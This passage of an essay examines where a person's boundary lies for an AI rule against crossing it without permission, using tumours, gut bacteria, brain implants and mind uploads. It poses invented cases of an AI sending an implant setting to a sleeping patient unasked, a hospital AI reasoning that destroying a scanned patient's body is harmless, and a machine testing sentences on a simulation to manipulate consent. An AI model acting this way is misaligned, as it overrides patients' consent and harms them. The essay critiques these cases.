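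The criterion works less well as a guide to whom a machine may harm. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin. Taken literally, the criterion stops counting those cells as part of the patient once the attack begins, which is when the patient most needs them protected. Likewise, a transplanted kidney would stop counting as part of its recipient during rejection and count again when the drugs took effect.

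Pradeu did not design the criterion for this purpose. In the later *The Centrality of Immunity in Biology and Medicine*, he agrees with a near-consensus that what counts as a biological individual depends on the question, and that individuality comes in degrees. Evolutionary biology already supplies another criterion, and metabolism or development might supply more. This position is sensible for biologists, but it means they can supply a level of description only after someone has decided what the boundary is for.

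Metaphysicians have a more general version of the problem, which is to say when several things make up one larger thing. Peter van Inwagen calls this the special composition question. An interesting answer must not use the idea of a part or a whole. The same restriction applies to a designer, since a machine learns nothing from being told that a person's boundary encloses all the person's parts.

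Van Inwagen holds that things compose something if and only if their activity constitutes a life, an answer Skowronski quotes from a 1990 book in *Cryptobiosis and Composition*. On his view, there are no tables, hands or brains, only living things and the simplest particles. Pruss (2026) points out in *Does it follow from van Inwagen's answer to the Special Composition Question* that a further assumption is needed to conclude that every complex thing is alive.

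Van Inwagen's answer removes many of the candidates for a boundary, because it implies that skin and tumours are not objects. But cells and people are both alive, so they still count as objects, and the two levels of description that were causing the trouble remain.

### A tumour and an antibiotic

Two ordinary medical acts show how much depends on the choice.

| Where the boundary lies | A tumour | Resident gut bacteria |
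|---|---|---|
| At the skin | Inside | Inside, if the skin's outline includes the gut |
| Around cells with the person's genome | Inside, allowing for mutations | Outside |
| Around what the immune system tolerates | Inside if it has escaped the immune system, outside if the immune system is destroying it | Inside while the immune system tolerates them |
| Around each living cell | Many separate boundaries | About 38 trillion separate boundaries |

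Dalrymple's scheme places a tumour inside the person's boundary. This hardly matters if the patient has agreed to have the tumour removed, but it matters more when a machine has permission for something else. Suppose a robot surgeon is removing an appendix and notices a small tumour that would never have caused any harm. If the tumour is part of the patient, removing it is a further boundary crossing, and the surgeon has to ask first. If it's a foreign growth, the surgeon might reasonably remove it without asking, as it would a splinter.

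Such tumours are common. Pradeu cites autopsies of people who died of other causes, which found prostate tumours in 30 to 70 per cent of men over 60 and thyroid tumours in 36 to 100 per cent of adults aged 50 to 70. A machine that classified tumours as outside the person would be free to remove them from a large share of older people without asking.

The immune criterion gives almost the reverse of what a doctor would want, because the tumours it most clearly counts as part of the patient are the dangerous ones. Pradeu describes cancer as a breakdown of the individual's unity. The immune system often destroys tumour cells before they do harm, but it has stopped controlling the dangerous tumours, or even helps them grow, so they pass the test of tolerance.

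Where the boundary of a person lies affects what a patient agrees to by taking an antibiotic. A pill taken for an infected cut kills the bacteria in the cut and many of those in the gut. If gut bacteria are outside the person, permission to take the pill covers everything the drug does to the patient's own body. If they are inside, the drug also destroys parts of the patient that the doctor may not have mentioned. Pradeu's criterion puts the infection outside and the tolerated gut bacteria inside, so under it the pill damages the patient while treating the infection.

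In a variant of this case, the patient has not given permission. A machine could slip bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria, into the person's food and wipe out a species of gut bacteria without damaging any human cells. A rule that protected only cells with the person's genome would allow this, but a rule that protected everything inside the skin, or whatever the immune system tolerates, would forbid it.

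A commenter under the compilation accepts that boundaries depend on theory, but thinks that different theories usually draw them in nearly the same place. This is true for a knife wound. But including gut bacteria in the body changes its weight by a negligible 0.2 kilograms while adding 38 trillion cells, more than half the combined total of human and bacterial cells.

### Keeping the old level

Redescription is less of a problem for a conventionalist. People ask a patient before an operation or a course of drugs, and learning more about cells doesn't change that practice. A system can therefore keep its old way of recognizing patients, arms and refusals, run it alongside the molecular model, and apply the rule to what it recognizes that way. If the molecular model predicts that a needle will enter an arm, the system can apply the rule as before.

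This works as long as everything that matters shows up at the old level. The bacteriophages would not show up there unless the person became ill. Gut bacteria are not new, but people who couldn't see them never had to decide whose they were. The finer description has exposed a question that the practice left open, much as invisible fluorides exposed one in the law of trespass.

Medical practice may already be changing. Pradeu reports that doctors increasingly try to manage the body's bacteria instead of killing as many as they can, and that faecal transplants have cured people infected with the gut bacterium *Clostridium difficile*. If patients come to think of their bacteria as their own, doctors will presumably start to ask about them. An AI system whose rules were fixed at the old level of description would miss that change.

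On the learnability view, a finer description is a threat only if it makes the coarser one useless. This happens in the toy body, where the cells are independent. No cell's state gives any information about the others, so a learner that can track them all has no use for the majority. Real cells, however, share a blood supply, and when the person dies, nearly all of them soon die too. A sample from any one of many tissues would be enough to tell whether the person is alive, so "alive" is close to a natural latent.

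Cell turnover is another reason for a learner to keep the person in its model. Blood cells last between a day and several months, so a system predicting someone's blood next year has to represent something that outlasts the cells. Dalrymple expects boundaries in general to be useful for modelling at several levels. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he compares using them to dividing a fluid into small regions and tracking the net flow across their edges.

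Human researchers have so far kept both cells and anatomical structures in their descriptions of the body. *Cell Type Populations for 3D Anatomical Structures of the Human Reference Atlas* describes a map that sorts 27.6 million cells by type and groups them under 73 anatomical structures. This is weak evidence about other minds, because the people who made the map already had the concept of an organ.

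Even if every capable learner kept both levels of description, the rule would still need to specify which one it protects. A learner would also keep a concept for a tumour, because a tumour grows and spreads in ways that the surrounding tissue doesn't, and one for each species of gut bacteria. All of these concepts help with prediction, but that alone doesn't show which of the things they describe are part of the person.

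### A person whose brain can be simulated

A fine enough description could also make people predictable. Chris Lakin, Dalrymple's interviewer in the dialogue, says that other agents are "sovereign" from an observer's perspective only to the extent that the observer lacks information about their internal state. If the observer had a detailed scan of a person's brain and could simulate it, Lakin says, "the boundaries abstraction falls apart".

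A finer description threatens any boundary that consists of an observer's ignorance. Suppose a modeller knows every bit inside and outside the toy body, and also which cells will copy at the next step. The modeller has nothing left to predict, so infiltration is zero by the modeller's own probabilities. It is also zero for every other way of dividing the world, including a line through the middle of the body, so the measure can no longer distinguish a good boundary from a bad one.

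A scan of only the inside would leave infiltration unchanged, because infiltration already assumes an observer who knows the whole inside. The toy body leaks 52 bits to that observer because the outside bits are still random. But exfiltration, the measure that stands for privacy, would fall to zero, because a modeller who already knows everything inside can learn nothing more about it. The modeller would then calculate that a person with no privacy had perfect privacy.

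A boundary defined by causal influence doesn't depend on what anyone knows. To test for influence, one changes the outside and sees what changes inside. If someone flipped every outside bit of the toy body, about 100 cells would take a different value at the next step, because that many cells copy at each step. A modeller would get the same number however well they had predicted all of this.

The need for permission doesn't come from uncertainty about the answer either. A nurse may be certain that a regular patient will agree to a blood test but still has to ask, because the rule requires the patient's decision, not just a correct prediction of it. A machine that could simulate the patient perfectly would still have to ask the real patient.

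Dalrymple had raised a similar worry just before Lakin's remark, that a system that models people's insides very well may naturally treat them as "NPCs", the program-controlled background characters in a video game. He suggests using boundaries to find the humans in the model, then defining a cooperative game in which they count as players however predictable they are. He says he hasn't thought much about the idea, but it has the right structure, because it locates people by causal separation and doesn't require them to be unpredictable.

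Prediction makes it easier to get around a person's boundary without crossing it. A machine with a good simulation of someone could test ten thousand sentences on the simulation, then say to the real person only the one that gets them to agree.

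## Brain-computer interfaces: where does the person end?

Unlike gut bacteria, which lived in people long before anyone could describe them, brain implants are new, so the old cases include no judgments about them. Their makers also design them to carry influence between a brain and a machine without using the senses or the muscles, which counts as a crossing under the boundary rule.

The simplest implants use electrodes only to record the electrical activity of neurons, which software turns into something useful, such as the movement of a cursor. Others stimulate, delivering small currents that change what the neurons do. A closed-loop device does both, and its software uses the recordings to determine when to stimulate. Science News' *A custom brain implant lifted a woman’s severe depression* describes one that interrupts brain activity linked to the woman's low mood.

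Implants that stimulate the brain are already common. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a 2021 New Yorker article, estimated that at least 200,000 people had a neural implant, mostly for deep brain stimulation to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Implants that decode what a person is trying to do or say are still experimental. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds that they are starting to move from short laboratory sessions into people's homes, but that studies are small and long-term follow-up is patchy.

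*UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a man with a paralysing disease has used a speech implant every day for two years without researchers present, and works full time. In September 2026, Paradromics announced that the first person with its fully implanted device had talked to her grandchildren on a live phone call in words she chose herself. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists active trials for controlling devices and for speech, and an upcoming trial for restoring sight. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, 2026) describes a stroke patient whose implant, made by the German company CorTec, stimulated his brain to help him recover and let him control a computer. Alexander reports that the leading companies are now moving from early studies to the pivotal trials that regulators require.

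### A rule learned on skin

A rule learned from examples like injections and pickpocketing gives odd results when applied to brain implants. The surgery to put the implant in is a major boundary crossing, and the patient agrees to it. Afterwards, someone can change the settings by radio from another room without touching the patient, who may feel nothing when the signal arrives. If the rule covered only broken skin, it would treat a flu jab as more serious than a command that changes how often the implant stimulates the patient's brain. Extending it to every signal that passes through the skin would cover the command but also forbid phone calls.

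Asking whether something is inside the body doesn't help much either, because an implant may be inside while the program that controls it runs elsewhere. Cavuoto, the editor of a neurotechnology newsletter, quotes an implant user named Ellis who worries that her device has no security. Ellis says she depends on the fact that "nobody in my life wants to hack my device".

Critch's two measures suit implants better than a boundary drawn at the skin does. Reading from the brain tends to raise exfiltration, the leak from inside to outside, and writing to it tends to raise infiltration, the leak from outside to inside. But both measures depend on what counts as the person's own actions and perceptions. If the words from a speech implant count as the patient's actions, like ordinary speech, they add nothing to exfiltration. The leak is then whatever else the electrodes pick up, such as a word the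 patient thought of and decided not to say. An implant that restores sight has to count as part of the patient's perception, or everything the patient saw through it would be a crossing. So someone has to decide which side of the boundary the device is on before anyone can measure a leak.

### The implant that Rita Leggett lost

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, was 49 when surgeons gave her an experimental brain implant in November 2010. NeuroVista, the Seattle company that made it, was testing it on fifteen people. A strip of sixteen electrodes on the surface of her brain recorded its activity, and a transmitter in her chest sent the recordings to a handheld unit. The unit showed a red light about fifteen minutes before a seizure, which gave her time to take a drug that prevented it. She had been having about three seizures a month, and according to the Miami Herald's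 *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*, she had none during the two-year trial.

Then NeuroVista ran out of money. The battery was designed to last three years, and nobody would be there to help if a wire broke or the site became infected. Leggett tried to buy the device, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage to pay for it. Surgeons removed it in 2013. She later told researchers, "I would've done anything to keep it," and said of the loss, "It was a part of me."

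*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) draws on interviews with Leggett over six years. The researchers found that the implant had given her a stronger sense of being able to act, and that losing this when it was removed did her lasting harm. They suggest the removal may have infringed her rights. Ienca compared it to taking out someone's organ without consent, and said that only medical necessity could justify it. The researchers also appealed to the right to physical and mental integrity in the European Union's charter of rights, but the charter didn't apply to an American company's trial in Australia, so this is better read as a moral argument than a legal one. The New Yorker's account is gentler on the people involved, who let Leggett keep the implant for as long as they could and whose sympathy she was grateful for.

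Leggett's implant only read from her brain, and its warnings reached her through a light she could see. By Critch's measures, it raised exfiltration and left infiltration unchanged, yet she thought of it as part of herself. NeuroVista could also have ended the warnings without surgery, by switching off the handheld unit. A rule against crossings would have forbidden removing the electrodes without her permission, but it would not have required anyone to replace the battery or keep the software running. She valued a working system, which other people had to maintain. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a systematic review, finds growing recognition that existing law may not deal adequately with the risks of removing such devices.

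Other patients felt differently about the same hardware. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six people from the trial. Four said the device had given them more confidence. A fifth mostly ignored it and said it wasn't an integral part of them. The sixth said it made her feel she had no control. Hannah Galvin, whom the New Yorker interviewed, hated hers from the start because its light flashed constantly. The device was correctly predicting up to a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She felt as if someone else were inside her head.

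If these reports are evidence about where a person ends, the position of the hardware can't settle the question. A defender of the objective view could reply that the two women's devices played different causal roles. Leggett took a drug when hers warned her, so it became part of a process that kept her well, whereas a hundred alerts a day could hardly do the same for Galvin. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't cover every case. A heart patient may hate the pacemaker that keeps them alive, and most people would still count it as part of the patient when applying the boundary rule.

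### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known argument that a person can include things outside the body, in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, and part of that belief was in the notebook.

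Clark and Chalmers argue in "The Extended Mind" that if we would call a process part of someone's thinking when it happened inside the head, we should call it that wherever it happens. They don't include every useful object. Otto's notebook counts because he uses it constantly, can easily consult it, trusts it without checking, and endorsed each entry when he wrote it. They also conclude that interfering with a person's surroundings can be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

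The main objection comes from Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who accuse Clark and Chalmers of confusing interacting closely with a mind with being part of it. The metal strip in a thermostat bends and straightens with the temperature of the room, but that doesn't make the room part of the strip's bending. To show that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, one would need an account of what makes a process mental, and Adams and Aizawa think a notebook wouldn't satisfy it.

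Clark and Chalmers can answer that their argument relies on the notebook's role in Otto's life, not on mere interaction. But that role is a matter of degree, so a designer would have to decide how much trust and use are enough. Leggett's device does well on their conditions, since she kept it beside her day and night and acted on its warnings. Galvin did not trust hers in the relevant sense, because she never accepted what it indicated about her. The argument therefore roughly matches what the two women said, because it makes the boundary depend partly on their attitudes.

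The boundary rule may not require a definition of the mind. If someone burns Otto's notebook, Otto loses the address whether or not he also loses a belief. The argument matters more for deciding whether the burning damages his property or injures him.

### What the law now counts as part of a person

American courts extended the person beyond the skin long before there were brain implants. Emmit Fisher, a Black mathematician at NASA, was at a buffet lunch in a hotel club when the manager snatched the plate from his hand and shouted that the club would not serve a Black man. Nobody touched Fisher's body, and he didn't claim to have feared that anyone would. The lower courts ruled against him, but in *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel, Inc.* (1967), the Texas Supreme Court held that grabbing the plate was a battery and awarded him $900.

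Justice Greenhill's opinion relies on a legal treatise that protects anything "customarily regarded as part of the other's person". The plate passes this test while Fisher holds it and presumably fails once he puts it down. It counts as part of him mainly because of custom, since Critch's definition would put a plate in the environment, and its loss would reach Fisher only through touch and sight. The opinion also says that the custom protects a person's dignity. It does not cover objects that lack the kind of connection with the body that a held plate has. Leggett's handheld unit would probably qualify while she was holding it, but the laboratory computers that learned to read her brain would not.

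Chile was the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Neural Rights*, Congress passed the amendment in October 2021, and it also covers information derived from brain activity. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped to start the reform, then took the American company Emotiv to court over data from its Insight headset, which records the brain's electrical activity from outside the skull. An AI that had learned to place a person's boundary at the skin would treat such a headset like a hat. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court held that storing and selling Girardi's data violated his physical and psychic integrity as well as his privacy, and ordered Emotiv to delete it. The company told Context, a news outlet, that it would do so and had halted sales in Chile. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in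 a Gray Zone* points out that the constitution doesn't determine who supervises a score or profile that software later produces from brain activity, or what remedy a person has.

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation with a broader set of principles in November 2025. According to a guide from three of UNESCO's national commissions, it covers neural data and other data that can reveal a mental state, such as eye movements and heart rate. Under the recommendation, states should require an explicit opt-in or another legal basis before anyone collects neural data, except in life-threatening emergencies, and should address the ethical problems of closed-loop environments. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* adds that people should be free to choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology. The recommendation isn't legally binding, so its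 protections depend on states acting on it.

In the United States, the states have moved first. Collins (2026), in *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, testimony to Vermont's legislature, describes the first four laws as extensions of consumer privacy law. All four protect information from measurements of the nervous system, but Mathews (2025), in *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States*, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* show that their definitions have different gaps:

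| State | What the definition leaves out |
|---|---|
| Colorado | Data that nobody uses, or intends to use, for identification |
| California | Inferred data |
| Montana | Non-neural information |
| Connecticut | Signals from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, such as those in the arm |

Delaware was one of two more states to act in 2026. Its governor signed a law on 2 September that takes effect in January 2027. According to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*, companies will need opt-in consent to process neural data, and the law also covers inferences from other data when someone uses them to reveal a sensitive fact. The law closes some of the gap that Chile left.

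Vermont Legislature's *No. 101* (2026) recognizes a right to protection from "unauthorized access to or manipulation of" brain activity, so it covers stimulating the brain as well as reading from it. All the other state laws are about reading. The difference matters because an update that makes an implant stimulate more often needn't collect any data, so a privacy law may not apply to it, though medical device rules might. It's less clear what happens to someone who violates the right Vermont recognizes. The version Vermont's House passed was 32 pages long and would have banned people from collecting data from a brain-computer interface, with limited exceptions. The final Act is five pages long, and the law firm Downs Rachlin Martin describes it as a statement of rights.

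### An update in the night

Suppose a patient has a closed-loop implant for depression, which stimulates the brain whenever a brain signal rises above a threshold that the patient and a doctor chose together. An AI system that manages these implants concludes that a lower threshold would probably suit the patient better, and sends the new setting by radio while the patient is asleep, without being asked. This case is invented, but *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* predicts that future devices will use machine learning, sometimes with no control by the user. It adds that on many accounts an integrated implant and its software become part of the person "in a strict sense", like an organ.

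Whether the update is a crossing depends on where the implant sits relative to the person's boundary. Suppose, for example, that the brain signal has ten equally likely levels. The old setting stimulates at the top two levels and the new one at the top three. Each pulse has an unmistakable effect within one time step. An observer knows everything about the patient's present state but thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI sends the update.

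| Where the implant belongs | The update | The pulses | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not a crossing, since one outside thing changes another | Crossings, which the patient agreed to under the old setting | 0.1 bits at each step while the setting is in doubt |
| Inside the person | A crossing without permission, so a violation | Internal events, like heartbeats | 1 bit when the update arrives |
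| Passive boundary, like an eye | Not a crossing | Treated like perception | 0 |

With the implant in the environment, the update matters only at the third-highest level, which occurs a tenth of the time. The observer is then missing one bit, so infiltration averages 0.1 bits. At all other levels, the brain signal alone determines whether the implant fires, so the pulses add nothing to infiltration, however strong they are. If a remote operator fired the implant as often as it fires under the old setting, but at moments unrelated to the brain signal, infiltration would be 0.72 bits. As with the certain injection, infiltration would fall to zero in every row if the observer knew what was coming.

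The last row shows a weakness in Critch's arrows. They allow the outside to affect the passive boundary directly, and the passive boundary to affect the inside, so they don't distinguish using a sense from altering it. Showing someone a picture is very different from operating on their eye. For an implant that restores sight, sending an image is like showing the picture and rewriting the software is like operating on the eye, but both arrive as signals from outside. A speech implant is an easier case because it belongs to the active boundary, which the outside may not affect directly. An AI that secretly changed which words the implant produced would therefore be crossing the patient's boundary.

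On the objective view, the implant belongs on whichever side of the boundary gives the best causal separation. If it runs its own software for months and receives only an occasional message, it is tied much more closely to the brain than to the outside, so it falls inside the boundary and the update is a violation. If a distant server makes every decision, the implant is more like someone else's tool, and the patient's permission has to cover the pulses rather than the update. Awkwardly, a company could move an implant from the first category to the second by connecting it permanently to its servers, so constant interference would make each new setting less of a boundary crossing.

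The source of a change matters too. Suppose the implant lowers its own threshold after learning from the patient's brain. If the implant is part of the person, this change doesn't cross the boundary, but it would if the AI had sent the same setting. The patient might reasonably object to either change.

A conventionalist would ask whether people treat such updates like a change of treatment, which doctors discuss with the patient first, or like new phone software, which companies install overnight. A rule that always draws the boundary at the skin would allow the update because nothing touches the patient, but a convention that changes with practice would probably forbid it. An implant is at least as closely connected with the body as a plate is, and the Oregon judges who counted invisible fluorides as a trespass show that courts don't always require visible contact. Vermont's new right also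 supports forbidding it. This prediction is a guess, since people have yet to decide, and patients may come to prefer automatic updates, at least for security.

Capable learners would almost certainly keep track of the setting. It affects the patient's mood on both Monday and Friday, so a learner predicting either would treat the patient and the implant together. But the same learner would also group the implant with others of the same model. If a thousand patients have the same software, an engineer can read the version from any one implant and predict faults in the rest. Both groupings are close to natural latents, but the first treats the implant as part of a patient and the second as one of a company's thousand machines. The learnability view gives no reason to apply the boundary rule to the first grouping rather than the second, although it does make it likely that a capable AI would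 know its update was going to change a person.

If the update does need permission, the AI has to ask before it sends the new setting, because a patient asked the next morning would answer in the mood the update had produced.

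## Uploads: what does the rule protect when a mind can be copied?

With an implant, there is one patient to ask. If a laboratory copied the patient's mind into a computer, there might be two, and they might give different answers.

Whole brain emulation means running a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal workings at a chosen level of detail. Uploading means doing this with one person's brain, in the hope that the person carries on in the computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one.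 The distinction comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap for the field.

### How far uploading has come

Nobody has uploaded a person, a mouse or even a fly. The largest connectome, or wiring map, of a whole brain is that of a male fruit fly. Researchers cut the fly's brain and nerve cord into very thin slices, imaged them with electron microscopes, and used AI and human proofreaders to trace the neurons. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the map contains 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, count 125 million connections between the neurons.

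A connectome leaves out much of what a simulation needs. As Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), it gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strong they are, how long signals take to cross them, or how each neuron responds electrically. The simplest fly simulation gives every neuron the same settings and multiplies all the connections by a single constant, which its makers found by trial and error. The simulation still reproduces some of the circuits for feeding and grooming.

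In March 2026, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* described connecting that simulation to a virtual body, which walked to some food, cleaned its antennae and ate. The company acknowledged that the walking came from controllers trained separately to imitate flies, that engineers chose by hand how neurons would affect the body, and that learning and hormones were largely missing. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that even random signals sent through such a body could produce what looks like fly behaviour. It proposes testing, among other things, whether the model carries an individual fly's memories, which this one doesn't.

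Mammals are much further off. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre containing about 120,000 of them. The largest human piece is about the same size, which is 0.00007 per cent of a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary of a report by Zanichelli and colleagues, estimates that images of a whole human brain would fill at least a zettabyte, which is a billion terabytes. Nobody has recorded the activity of even 95 per cent of the neurons in any animal.

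AI has helped cut the cost of tracing one neuron from about $16,500 in the first roundworm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Tracing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain at that price would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. The Allen Institute reports that scientists now think human emulation will eventually happen but is probably a few decades away. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) points out that it could come sooner if AI automates the research.

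All of these maps come from dead brains, and making them destroys the tissue, so with present methods nobody could have both a living original and a copy.

### Who survives being copied

Whether an upload would be the same person depends on what a person is. Sauchelli compares the two most popular answers, animalism and the psychological approach, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*.

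Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism. The philosopher Eric Olson, an animalist, argues that there is an animal sitting in your chair, and that it has a working brain, so presumably it thinks. If you were something other than the animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair. Olson accepts the awkward consequence that if surgeons moved only your cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, into another body, you would stay behind without it, as you would after donating a kidney. An emulation isn't an organism, so on this view it is at best somebody new.

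Most people feel that they would go wherever their mind went, and Sauchelli notes that this intuition supports the psychological approach, on which a person continues as long as enough of their memories, intentions and character do. But a mind could continue in two places. Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys the body and builds an exact replica on Mars. A newer machine leaves the original alive, though with a damaged heart and only days to live. The men on Earth and Mars both continue the traveller's psychology, but they are two people, so the traveller can't be identical to both.

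A defender of the psychological approach can add that a person survives only if exactly one later person is psychologically continuous with them. But then whether you survive may depend on whether a technician made a spare copy in another room, which seems absurd. Parfit concluded that we should care about psychological continuity rather than identity, and we can have that continuity with two people at once.

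That may comfort the traveller, but the boundary rule still has to specify whose permission counts. Suppose, in an example that isn't Parfit's, that a woman lets a laboratory copy her mind and agrees to let it delete the copy after a week. The copy wakes up, remembers agreeing, and objects. The laboratory needs the copy's permission whether the copy is somebody new or a continuation of the woman. If the copy is somebody new, her agreement can't permit anything done to it. If it is a continuation of her, it can withdraw that agreement, just as a patient can change their mind before an operation.

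David Braddon-Mitchell and Kristie Miller take a third position, that conventions partly make us the persons we are. On their view, a person is a conscious being plus a set of practices, some of them mental, such as dreading a particular future person's pain. People would survive Parfit's machine if their community treated it as a way to travel, but not if it treated the machine as killing them and making a replica. Such cases puzzle us because our practices are unsettled.

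It is hard to believe that whether I die in the scanner depends partly on what my neighbours think. A conventionalist could reply that the neighbours don't affect what happens to the body or the experiences, only whether those events count as the end of a person. This is more plausible, but it leaves out what most people entering the machine would want to know.

These theories don't match the three groundings one to one. Psychological continuity is as much a fact about the world as biological life is, so someone who thinks the causal structure of the world determines the boundary could accept either theory.

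### Seven things to do with a mind

Suppose that scanning works, that the original can survive it, and that someone does each of the following without permission.

| Act | Objective grounding | Conventional grounding | Learnability grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning a living person | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Storing the scan | No further crossing | Violation where people treat brain data as part of the person | Depends on whether the rule follows the body or the mind |
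| Running the scan | No crossing, but a new boundary may form | Undecided | No crossing if the copy is a new person |
| Editing the running copy | Violation if the copy has its own boundary | No violation while people treat copies as software | Violation |
| Pausing the copy | Depends on the clock | No violation while people treat copies as software | Probably no crossing |
| Deleting the copy | Depends on the clock | No violation while people treat copies as software | Violation, unless the rule protects only the pattern and another copy exists |
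| Destroying the original | Violation | Violation, unless the practice changes | Violation if the rule follows the body, perhaps not if it follows the mind |

Everyone can agree that scanning a brain crosses the person's boundary, because it takes information out of their head without going through anything they say or do. On the objective view, the crossing ends with the scan. The file is then part of the environment, and keeping it affects the person no more than keeping a photograph would. A conventionalist may disagree, since Chile's Supreme Court found that even storing a man's brain recordings violated his integrity. On the learnability view, the brain and the file reveal the same memories, so those memories are close to a natural latent over the pair. A rule that follows this latent puts the file inside the person's boundary, while a rule that follows living tissue leaves it outside.

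Running the scan does nothing to the original's body, and the copy can't give permission before it exists. People may still come to forbid it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that pirating software can amount to kidnapping when the software is a mind.

Editing raises a problem for the objective view, because a copy's boundary consists of whatever stops other people from writing to the computer's memory. If the operator starts the emulation and leaves it alone, its next state depends only on its present state and what it perceives, as Critch's definition requires. But if the operator rewrites it every few seconds, infiltration is always high and hardly any boundary is left to violate, so the rule would give the least protection to the copies that people interfere with most.

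Whether pausing a copy counts as crossing its boundary depends on how one measures time. A pause stops the copy from thinking in clock time, but if one counts time in the copy's own steps, its next state is exactly what it would have been, so nothing has crossed the boundary. A designer shouldn't count time in the copy's steps, because a deleted copy has no next step. Critch's measure would have nothing to compare and would register no crossing for the deletion.

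### One per cent a month

Chalmers describes a case that seems to support the view that a person can survive uploading. Each month, doctors replace one per cent of Dave's brain with circuits that do exactly what the old neurons did. After a hundred months, no neurons remain. Dave seems to survive each operation, and if he survives every one, he survives the whole series. Anyone who denies that he survives the series has to name the month in which he died or say that he faded away gradually.

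The case also tests whether any grounding gives a sharp point at which the boundary moves. By Critch's measure, the boundary doesn't move. If the circuits respond as the neurons did and add no new route in, infiltration is the same in month 100 as it was at the start. Now suppose that each month's circuits come with a radio link, through which the manufacturer has a 50 per cent chance of flipping one setting at each time step. Each link adds one bit of infiltration and the silicon itself adds none, so infiltration rises steadily to 100 bits and no month stands out.

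Olson's view doesn't pick out a month either. Dave's heart and lungs keep working throughout, so the organism survives, though it is unclear whether the circuits are parts of him or devices he carries, like a pacemaker. A sharp dividing point appears only if someone later moves the circuits that replaced his cerebrum into a robot, in which case Olson's view implies that Dave stays in the hospital bed.

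For a capable learner, the answer depends on what it observes. At first, any sample of Dave's brain identified him by its genome, which takes about 33 bits. After the first month, one sample in a hundred is a circuit with no genome, so the average uncertainty about whose brain a sample came from is 0.33 bits. This average rises by another 0.33 bits every month until it reaches 33. But a learner that compares Dave on Monday with Dave on Friday sees no change, because his memories and habits are the same at every stage.

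Only a convention can set a sharp point at which Dave becomes an upload. A legislature that needed a date for its law could choose month 51, and a different legislature might choose month 90. Without a law, people would probably never draw a line, since Dave would go home to his family after every operation.

### The patient on the hard drive

The most dangerous mistake a system could make about uploads takes only a few steps. Imagine that a hospital's AI system has a scan of a patient and needs the bed. It reasons as follows:

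1. A person is a pattern of information.
2. The hospital has stored this patient's pattern.
3. So the patient is safe as long as the file is.
4. So destroying the body crosses no boundary.

With present technology, the claim about storage is false. A connectome lacks the strengths of the synapses, and no one has shown how to recover a person's memories from one. A scan also goes out of date, because it doesn't include the patient's later thoughts. University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, about a review of "digital twins" of the brain, explains that a twin has to keep changing as the living brain does. But better scanners would weaken these replies, and if scanning destroyed the brain, it would have no later thoughts for the scan to miss.

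Someone who holds the objective view can grant that people are patterns and still reject the conclusion, because the boundary is a causal separation around a process that keeps itself going. Making a file doesn't change that separation. The patient still breathes and makes decisions, and the file can't give permission for anything because it does neither.

A conventionalist can reject the claim that a person is a pattern, or at least deny that neuroscience could establish it. If Braddon-Mitchell and Miller are right, a community's practices help settle what its members can survive, and no community treats a file as a living patient. When a patient dies, relatives would still hold a funeral even if the hospital had a backup of the patient's mind. The weakness of this reply is that practices change, and a persuasive system could help change them.

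The learnability view offers the least protection. The body and the file share the pattern, so a system that follows that latent has some reason to accept the first two steps. It can resist the last one, because predicting what happens on the ward requires distinguishing a patient who can ask for water from a file that can't. But the system keeps both concepts, and someone still has to tell it which one the rule protects.

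A better reply, which doesn't depend on the grounding, is that the rule requires permission, while the inference concerns only survival. A nurse has to ask before a blood test even though the patient will certainly survive it. Bostrom and Shulman believe that an emulation can count as survival, much like waking from a coma. Yet they say only that moving a mind between computers need not be objectionable if it is consensual.

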